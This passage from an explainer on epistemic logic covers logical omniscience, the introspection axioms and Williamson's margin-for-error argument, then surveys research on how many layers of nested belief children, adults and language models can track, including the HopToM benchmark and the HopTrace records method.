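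Logicians have proposed several repairs. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1988) added awareness. At each world, each agent has a set of formulas she is aware of, and she explicitly knows $\varphi$ when $K_a\varphi$ is true and $\varphi$ is in the set. If "the tag's number is not prime" isn't in Ann's set, she doesn't explicitly know it. The sets can be chosen to block any unwanted consequence, but nothing restricts the choice, so Ann could be aware of "$p$ and $q$" and not of "$q$ and $p$". The method also doesn't explain how she could come to know something new by thinking.

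Another repair adds impossible worlds, where the usual rules for truth don't apply. Ann may be unable to rule out a world where the tag reads 8051 and 8051 is prime. The clause for $K$ stays the same, so she can know the number without knowing that it isn't prime. But if every impossible world is allowed, she can also know "$p$ and $q$" without knowing $p$, and knowing one thing never implies knowing another. Hintikka, who defended a version of the idea in 1975, wanted only worlds whose contradictions are too subtle for the agent to notice, but it is difficult to say how subtle that is.

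Sonja Smets and Anthia Solaki, whose work Ying and colleagues cite in discussing their raters, treat each inference as an action that takes effort. If Ann knows $p$, $p\rightarrow q$ and $q\rightarrow r$ but has the capacity for only one step of reasoning, she can come to know $q$ but not $r$. With two steps she can also come to know $r$. Applying a rule removes impossible worlds that violate it, so her knowledge grows without new evidence. Harder rules can take more effort, which experiments on human reasoning could measure. This seems the most promising way to account for the maze results, where people coped with simple implications but lost track of longer ones.

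The remaining option is to keep the logic but reinterpret what it describes. Hintikka's 1962 rules concern which statements are defensible, not whether people draw every consequence of what they know. If Ann says that she knows the tag reads 8051 but that the number may be prime, someone can show her by argument alone that she has to take something back. Logical omniscience is harmless for a computer scientist asking what a processor's readings imply, since nobody supposes that the processor performs the inference. In reports about people, $K_a\varphi$ then often describes what follows from Ann's information rather than what she would say if asked.

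### Knowing that one knows

Hintikka defended axiom 4, by which whoever knows something knows that she knows it, without assuming that people can look into their own minds. He used a strong sense of "know", in which a person who knows $p$ has grounds that no further information would overturn. If Ann knew $p$ but failed to know it in some situation compatible with everything she knows, then for all she knows, she might learn something that would make her withdraw her claim to know $p$. Her grounds would then not be conclusive, and she would not know $p$ after all. So if Ann knows $p$, she knows it in every situation she cannot rule out, which is what $K_aK_ap$ means.

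Hintikka rejected axiom 5, which says that agents who don't know something know that they don't know it. Suppose a friend misleads Bob into believing that the key is in box 2. Bob doesn't know that the key is there, but he isn't aware that he doesn't know. Axiom 5 suits agents that are never wrong, such as processors that read variables.

The best-known argument against axiom 4, from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), concerns inexact knowledge. Suppose Ann sees a jar of exactly 100 keys across the room and can't count them from there. Let $E_n$ stand for "the jar holds exactly $n$ keys".

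1. Ann knows that the jar isn't empty: $K_a\neg E_0$.
2. Her eyesight can't distinguish $n$ keys from $n+1$. So if there are $n+1$ keys, she does not know that there aren't $n$: $E_{n+1}\rightarrow\neg K_a\neg E_n$. She has thought about her eyesight, so she knows this for every $n$.
3. By axiom 4, if she knows that there aren't $n$ keys, she knows that she knows it.
4. From lines 2 and 3 she can infer that there aren't $n+1$ keys. By axiom K, she knows this too.

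Starting from $n=0$ and repeating the last two lines a hundred times, we get $K_a\neg E_{100}$. By axiom T, the jar does not hold 100 keys, which contradicts the fact that it does. Williamson avoids the contradiction by giving up axiom 4.

In one model, the worlds are the possible numbers of keys, and Ann's relation links any two numbers that differ by at most 10. Every number is linked to itself, so T holds. But the relation is not transitive, because 100 is linked to 90 and 90 to 80, while 100 is not linked to 80.

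| Report | True if the jar holds at least | With 100 keys |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least 85 keys | 85 | true |
| Ann knows that there are at least 85 | 95 | true |
| Ann knows that she knows it | 105 | false |

Each additional "knows" requires a further margin of ten keys. Ann knows there are at least 85, but she doesn't know that she knows it, because she can't rule out that there are 90, and if there were, she wouldn't know there are at least 85.

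One reply is that the fault lies instead with axiom K, since the argument applies it a hundred times and nobody reasons through that many steps. But each step is short, and giving up axiom K would not explain why the first one should fail. Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré reply that the argument mixes two kinds of knowledge. What Ann knows by looking has a margin for error, but her knowledge about her own eyesight comes from reflection. Line 2 limits only what she knows by looking, and line 3 gives her reflective knowledge of that limit, so the two kinds of knowledge need different operators.

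Denis Bonnay and Égré keep the non-transitive relation and change how it interprets repeated operators. Their semantics evaluates a second $K_a$ using the links from the original world, not those from the new one. "Ann knows that she knows there are at least 85" is then checked only against 90 to 110, and is true. This preserves axiom 4 but gives up the simple rule of evaluating each operator at the world the previous one led to.

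Robert Stalnaker has defended introspection with a different picture, which one can adapt to the jar. Ann's information is that the jar looks as if it holds about 100 keys. Suppose that under normal conditions a jar looks like this when it holds between 90 and 110. Then whichever number in that range is correct, she leaves open the whole range, so her relation is an equivalence relation and axiom 4 holds. But line 2 fails. If the jar held exactly 90 keys and looked the same, Ann would know that it didn't hold 89, although she couldn't see the difference. I think intuition gives little help in deciding whether that is worse than knowing something without knowing that one knows it.

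Rose and Schaffer asked one group whether Kate *actually* knew the date and another whether she *thought* that she knew it. Of the 32 people in the first group, 63% said she knew it. Of the 33 in the second, 42% said she thought she knew it. Someone who doesn't think she knows something can hardly know that she knows it, so if the difference is real, some people attribute knowledge to Kate without attributing the knowledge that she knows, which axiom 4 requires. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. There was no such gap for belief, as 19% said Kate actually believed the date and 24% said she thought she believed it.

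## How many layers of belief people and language models can follow

Epistemic logic allows any number of operators in a row, and each operator adds only one more link to follow. When Ann and Bob keep confirming each other's texts about the key, every text that arrives makes a deeper formula true. Most people lose track after a few texts, and psychologists have tried since the 1980s to find out how many layers people can follow.

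Studies count the layers in two ways. "Where does Bob think Ann thinks the key is?" contains two attitudes, so researchers who study children call it a second-order question. Most researchers who study adults also count the respondent's own thinking, which makes three. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers below leave out the respondent, so they equal the nesting depth of the question.

### Children and the ice-cream van

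In 1985 Perner and Wimmer extended their false-belief test to two layers. *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning* describes their story, which experimenters still use. John and Mary want to buy ice cream. John knows that the van has moved from the park to the church. Mary has found this out too, but John doesn't know that she has. Experimenters then ask where John thinks Mary will go.

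The right answer is the park. The van's real location, John's own belief and Mary's own belief would all give "the church", so a child who drops either layer gets it wrong.

Children start to pass such tests at six or seven, according to *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025), which cites the 1985 study. In *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, five-year-olds got only 17% of two-layer questions right. Most of their wrong answers would have been right for a one-layer question, and fewer gave the true state of affairs. So these children did reason about people's beliefs, but they stopped one layer too early.

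### Adults: four layers, seven or two

Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998) gave 77 undergraduates five short stories and asked about the characters' thoughts and about plain facts. Errors about thoughts rose steeply beyond four layers, while errors about facts did not. Stiller and Dunbar (2007) found that people who did better on questions about thoughts tended to have more friends in their innermost circle, whereas memory better predicted the size of a wider circle of frequent contacts.

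O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, reviewed the questions behind these studies and found many faulty. One supposedly four-layer question is about Simon, who imagines that Betty wants to marry Edward but that Edward wants to marry Susan, whom Jim would like to have married. This joins several short claims, none with more than two layers. Of the 50 questions about thoughts, 13 had this fault, and another seven could not be answered from the stories.

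O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories, each with seven layers of thoughts and, for comparison, seven layers of something else, such as possession. They filmed each story twice, once acted out and once read aloud by a storyteller. The 66 students then chose between two short films, only one of which fitted the story. They chose correctly about 90% of the time, and their accuracy did not fall between one layer and seven, though their confidence did. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* replicated the result, both with the original method and with a stricter one.

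Yet a person can choose the right answer without following the whole chain. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, call this a partial-chain strategy. One true-or-false statement from an earlier study has nine layers. Cutting layers off its beginning or its end gives sixteen shorter statements, and fourteen of them are false, like the full statement. Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions used by O'Grady and colleagues.

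They therefore wrote stories in which shortened chains usually lead to different answers. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The wind blows it under the car without Mary seeing, and then Mum goes indoors. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, but on the way in Gran suggests Mum's study instead. Mary finds Peter, and together they put the drawing in a book on the living-room shelf. After she leaves, Peter hides it in his bedroom.

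The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The answers to the whole chain and its parts are:

| Chain | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | Mum's study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | the kitchen |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | behind the bush |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | the box |
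| Peter thinks | his bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | the living-room shelf |

Participants chose among seven answers, so guessing would be correct 14% of the time. They could reread the story as often as they liked. On two stories from the older research, which Wilson and colleagues adapted to the same format, 80% of answers were correct. On the two new stories, 17% were correct, and a four-dollar bonus made no difference.

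In a second experiment with only the new stories, accuracy was 15%. It rose to 45% for people who were encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, promised £10 for a perfect score, and asked questions that built up the chain one layer at a time, starting with the innermost. Because these people received all three kinds of help, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Even with this help, most people got both stories right only for chains of one or two layers.

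The 90% and the 17% come from different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Watching actors may be easier than reading, but students also did well when a storyteller read out both the story and the questions. Partial chains probably explain more of the gap, although the replication with a stricter measure suggests they don't explain all of it.

Evidence from games also points to about two layers. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasoned about the others' reasoning without limit, they would all pick 0. In a single round, most people pick between 20 and 35, which fits about two steps of this reasoning. Over repeated rounds the picks drift towards 0, because players can start from the previous result and need only a step or two each time.

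### A logic with a limited number of perspectives

Logicians can build such a limit into the semantics. *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* (Top, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) does this for a card game called Aces and Eights. Each of three players gets two cards from a pack of four aces and four eights. Players see everyone's cards but their own, and take turns announcing whether they know what they hold.

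Suppose Ann and Bob each have an ace and an eight, Carol has two eights, and they speak in that order. In the first round they all say "I don't know", and so does Ann on her second turn. Now Bob can work out his cards:

1. He sees three eights and one ace, so he has either two aces or one card of each kind.
2. Suppose he has two aces. If Ann had two eights, Bob would have seen four eights in the first round and known his own cards. If Ann had two aces, Carol would have seen four aces and known hers.
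3. Neither of them knew, so Ann could have concluded on her second turn that she had one card of each kind.
4. She said that she didn't know. Bob therefore doesn't have two aces, and he must have one card of each kind.

Bob reasons here about what Ann could infer from what he and Carol knew. Top and colleagues call this second-order reasoning because Bob takes Ann's point of view and, within it, someone else's.

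In their logic, a formula is true or false for an agent $i$ with a number $l$ of changes of perspective left. The truth clause for $K_j\varphi$ follows agent $j$'s links as usual, and $l$ drops by one only if $j$ is not $i$. "Bob knows that Bob knows" therefore uses no more changes of perspective than "Bob knows", which fits the S5 rule that repeating an agent's own operator adds nothing.

At $l=0$, a player has no worlds left to check for other agents, so every formula $K_j\varphi$ about another agent is vacuously true, even when $\varphi$ is a contradiction. Such a player ignores announcements about what others know. Within the limit, players are still logically omniscient.

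Too low a limit can also make players overconfident. Suppose Ann has two aces instead and the other cards stay the same. On his second turn, Bob says that he knows his cards. Ann sees three eights and one ace, so she could have two aces or one card of each kind. A second-order Ann assumes that Bob is a first-order reasoner, who would know his cards only if she had two aces, so she announces that she has two aces. She is right only by luck, because a perfect reasoner in Bob's place would have known his cards in either case. She should have said "I don't know".

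Top and colleagues compared the logic with data from an earlier experiment by Cedegao, Ham and Holliday, in which 211 people each played ten games against two computer players that reasoned perfectly. For each order from zero to five, a program worked out what a player of that order would say at every turn. The logic predicted 72% of decisions on average when each person was assigned the order that fitted them best. A model of random guessing was a better fit for only six people.

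The largest group, just over 35% of participants, fitted second-order reasoning best. The paper's abstract calls this group a majority, but the detailed results don't support that. Another 14% fitted fifth-order reasoning, but that result is doubtful because a cautious player who always answers "I don't know" is right in many of the hardest games and can appear to reason that deeply.

### One event or four

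Nesting depth is therefore a poor measure of how hard a question is. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, propose a better one and use this example:

*Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?*

Suppose all four are in the kitchen when somebody puts the cake in the fridge, and each sees the others watching. This one event is enough to give the answer "in the fridge", however many names the question contains.

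Now suppose that people leave the kitchen one by one. Nobody who has left learns anything more, and those who remain know this.

| Event | Who sees it | Where the cake ends up | Chains that the event supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | the table | all four chains |
| 2 | Amy, Ben and Carol | the fridge | Amy; Amy–Ben; Amy–Ben–Carol |
| 3 | Amy and Ben | the oven | Amy; Amy–Ben |
| 4 | Amy | the cupboard | Amy |

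An event supports the chain Amy–Ben if Amy saw it and thinks Ben saw it too. For Amy–Ben–Carol, Amy must also think that Ben thinks Carol saw it. The latest event that supports a chain determines the nested belief, for example what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks.

To find the effective order of a question, start with the outermost name and add the others one at a time. For a question with $k$ names this gives $k$ chains. Let $s_j$ be the latest event that supports the chain of the first $j$ names. The effective order is the number of distinct events among them:

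$$r=|\{s_1,\ldots,s_k\}|\leq k$$

In the story where everyone watches together, $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the same event, so $r=1$. In the table, $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ are events 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so $r=4$. Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is on the table. A question has full effective order when $r=k$, as in the table.

A question can have full effective order and still allow shortcuts. Dan believes that the cake is on the table, so a respondent who considers only his belief also gets the right answer. If Dan came back alone and found the cake in the cupboard, that shortcut would fail. But Carol would still think that Dan thinks it is on the table, so a respondent could ignore Amy and Ben and still answer correctly.

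In the drawing story, by contrast, the chains that begin with Peter have only three distinct answers (the bedroom, the shelf and the box), so by this definition the story's effective order is 3, not 5. The question is still hard, because chains that drop the first names give wrong answers. A good test needs both checks, so You and colleagues separately check whether a simpler question has the same answer.

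### What earlier tests measured

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the deepest questions in three widely used tests for language models.

| Test | Nesting depth | Questions | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, just over half of the missing layers were missing because an added person had seen the same event as the people before them. In another third, people had seen different events, but the differences didn't affect the object in question. In the rest, one remark settled several layers at once. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's true location.

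These findings change how to read *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote seven short stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states and ten about facts. The mental-state statements range from order 2 to order 6, counting the respondent. The researchers collected 29,259 human responses, one per person, and tested five language models from 2023 or earlier.

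| Order, including the respondent | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 90% |

The human column gives the share of statements that the majority of people judged correctly, which is usually higher than an individual's accuracy. Because the only answers are true and false, random guessing would be right about half the time.

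People did better at order 5 than at order 4, and GPT-4 did better at order 6 than at order 4. Street and colleagues suggest that a separate cognitive process for deep nesting may start working at order 5, and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. Differences between the statements are a simpler explanation. You and colleagues found that the statements at orders 5 and 6 have only three or four nested attitudes, because the order also counts verbs that stand side by side. No statement above order 3 has full effective order, and many of the true ones repeat a nested thought that the story spells out. GPT-4 could match a human majority on these stories, but the results are weak evidence about how many perspectives people or GPT-4 can keep apart.

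Models can answer some questions about more deeply nested beliefs without being trained on them. Wang and Wang trained small networks only on one-layer questions about which container someone believes an object is in. With three containers, where guessing gives 33%, the networks got 56% to 79% of two-layer questions right and 46% to 69% of three-layer ones, depending on the complexity of the story. Wang and Wang sorted questions by nesting depth, so shared events may also account for part of this result.

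### Four models and twenty people

You and colleagues built a test, HopToM, by deciding who sees what before writing the stories. It has 100 situations, each written once as prose and once as dialogue. Every text comes with five questions of full effective order, one for each depth from one to five, and four control questions that have a shortcut. Respondents write their own answers. The table gives accuracy on the questions of full effective order for four models that answered without extended reasoning and for people in a small pilot study.

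| Respondent | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average of the models | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| People | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

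The slight rise from fourth to fifth order is probably an artefact. As in the cake story, the deepest layer depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that simply names an early location is sometimes right.

The pilot had 20 participants, who each read three stories and then answered 27 questions without looking back at the text. They answered 25 of 60 fourth-order controls correctly (41.7%), compared with 4 of 60 questions of full effective order (6.7%). This supports the idea that shortcuts account for much of people's apparent depth. But people did as well at third order as at first, which suggests that the details of the three stories matter a great deal. The models had the text in front of them, so the pilot doesn't show that models outperform people. The result is consistent with Wilson and colleagues, whose participants could reread and still did little better than chance on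 five layers.

The answer format also affects accuracy. When You and colleagues offered seven answer options, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the prose versions, controls included, rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. GPT-6 Sol barely changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. The options may provide clues or let a model eliminate answers.

The wrong answers resemble those of the five-year-olds. You et al. examined two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a shorter chain of beliefs. They then blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made that answer much less likely. When its error matched a shorter chain, hiding that paragraph made almost no difference, and hiding the paragraph that decided the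 shorter chain usually had the largest effect, so the model had used evidence for the wrong perspective.

### Perspective records and Kripke models

HopTrace, the method that You and colleagues propose, uses a short program instead of the language model to follow the chain of beliefs. The model reads the story once and writes a list of perspective records. Each record contains a value, such as "fridge", and lists who saw or heard it and who knows that they did. The program then finds the latest record that supports the full chain and returns its value.

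| Method | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Direct answer with extended reasoning | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| Records and program | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| Records and program, with extended reasoning | 83.2% | 85.8% |

Extended reasoning alone triples fourth-order accuracy, so the models can do better than their direct answers suggest. The program adds another 23 points. On a set of 90 questions, it answered every one correctly using records that You and colleagues wrote by hand, but scored 73.1% using records written by the models. The remaining errors on those questions therefore come from reading the story. When the language model applied the rules instead of the program, accuracy changed little for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but fell to 29% and 34% for the other two models, counting the controls.

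The records serve the same purpose as event models, in a simpler notation. People in the same group have common knowledge of the event, and an arrow from one group to another means that the first sees what the second has seen, but not vice versa. An example would be John watching from the window as Mary moves the chocolate. A record can also include someone who others wrongly believe saw the event. Beliefs persist until a later record changes them. One set of records can be used to answer any number of questions about the story, just as one Kripke model can.

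A Kripke model can represent far more than these records, though. Each record has one definite value for one thing, such as the location of the cake, so a belief can't contain "or", "not" or "some". You and colleagues also leave uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs inferred from indirect clues for later work, so an observer who watches Ann walk past box 1, for example, has nothing to record.

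The gap appears even in the simplest version of the key story, where Bob watches Ann look into the boxes but can't see what she finds. If a record with the value "box 1" lists Bob as watching Ann, the program wrongly answers that Bob thinks Ann thinks the key is in box 1. If the record leaves Bob out, the program falls back on an earlier event and loses the fact that he saw her look. The two-world Kripke model represents both that Bob saw Ann look and that he doesn't know what she found.
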